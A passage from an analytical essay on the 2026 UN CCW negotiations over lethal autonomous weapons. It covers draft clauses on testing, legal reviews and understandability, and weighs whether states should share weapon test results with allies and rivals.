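- **Training:** States should ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the responsible chain of command.

Another clause required internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate humanitarian law. It would not have required states to tell other countries about these incidents, and it probably would not have covered most friendly-fire accidents.

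Delegations then changed the text repeatedly. In discussions before the March session, some participants objected that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July that language was back, and the draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes with approval.

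On 3 September the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented another draft. His explanation is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. In den Bosch had removed a paragraph whose December version told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Armenia regretted that the new draft did not address transfers, which matter to states that import their weapons. The chair also said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the draft now required only that the weapon could be understood. This weakens the clause considerably, because a manual can make a weapon understandable even if the crew go on duty without reading it and do not know when the weapon fails.

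The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the agreed text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. However, UNODA now lists the final report among the meeting's documents.

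Governments also disagree about how far the text binds them. In March the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to drop a phrase separating the measures on reviews and testing from states' legal obligations, so that these measures could become law. By September the paragraph on legal reviews apparently used the word "must". But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews under its own existing obligations and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data.

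The text could still apply to older air defences. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. A Patriot battery can select and engage targets by itself in automatic mode, so it would probably meet the definition even while its crew used semi-automatic mode. The December draft left open the option of excluding certain types of systems later.

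The treaty's parties met in November to decide what to do with the text, and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately.

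### The case for openness

Sharing test results can save money. If five countries buy the same system and each needs to show an error rate below one in 1,000, each would have to fly 3,000 passes on its own, but only 600 if they pooled their results. This works only if they all use the same software version and plan their flights together so that the passes cover different conditions. Each country would also have to trust the other four to report their errors.

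Openness could also prevent accidents between allies. In the friendly-fire cases of 2003 and 2024, people acted without information that someone else on their side had. These cases do not show that sharing test results would have prevented the shootings, and no study appears to compare accident rates between allies that share a lot and those that share little. But the drawbacks of telling an ally when its aircraft are in danger are small compared with the loss of an aircraft and its crew.

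Openness is less certain to reassure rivals. Goussac and Boulanin describe legal reviews as a way for states to build confidence in one another. Suppose an automated battery shoots down a rival's patrol aircraft in peacetime. If the battery's owner had already disclosed that the software sometimes confuses aircraft with missiles, the rival might more readily believe it was an accident. But the rival might also suspect that the owner had prepared an excuse, and ask why the owner kept using automatic mode near the border.

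### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to disclosure is that an enemy could exploit it. An enemy who knew which flight path causes the software to mistake a drone for a missile could send cheap drones along it until the battery ran out of interceptors. Supporters of disclosure can reply that allies and crews need only a general warning, and that a state can withhold the details until engineers have corrected the fault. Secrecy also protects a weakness only for a time. Russia altered the trajectories of its missiles during the war in Ukraine, and an enemy that fires at a system every week can learn a great deal by watching the results. The objection is strong against publishing detailed test results during a war, but weak against publishing how a state reviews its weapons.

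Manufacturers worry about trade secrets, and Türkiye's statement shows that governments share this concern. A buyer can measure how often a system errs without seeing its code, but such tests may not reveal the cause of an error, which makes it hard to predict when the error will happen again. Outside evaluators can inspect more under a confidentiality agreement. Buyers have the best chance of obtaining more access while several suppliers are still competing for the contract, because a manufacturer has much less reason to agree once the military owns 20 batteries.

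Sceptics also point out that nobody can verify many of these statements. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could change a weapon's software or firing mode minutes after they left. A state could also publish only its good results. Russia holds that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, which leaves outsiders without a common standard for judging its claims.

Allies can partly overcome this problem by testing one another's systems in exercises and reading one another's accident records. Rivals can check much less, though they can see whether a government has published its procedures and, after an accident, compare its account with their own radar data. At international meetings, governments could at least press one another to explain how they keep their promises, but even this is difficult. At the November conference, disagreements over procedure prevented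 the parties from reviewing how they were implementing the existing convention.
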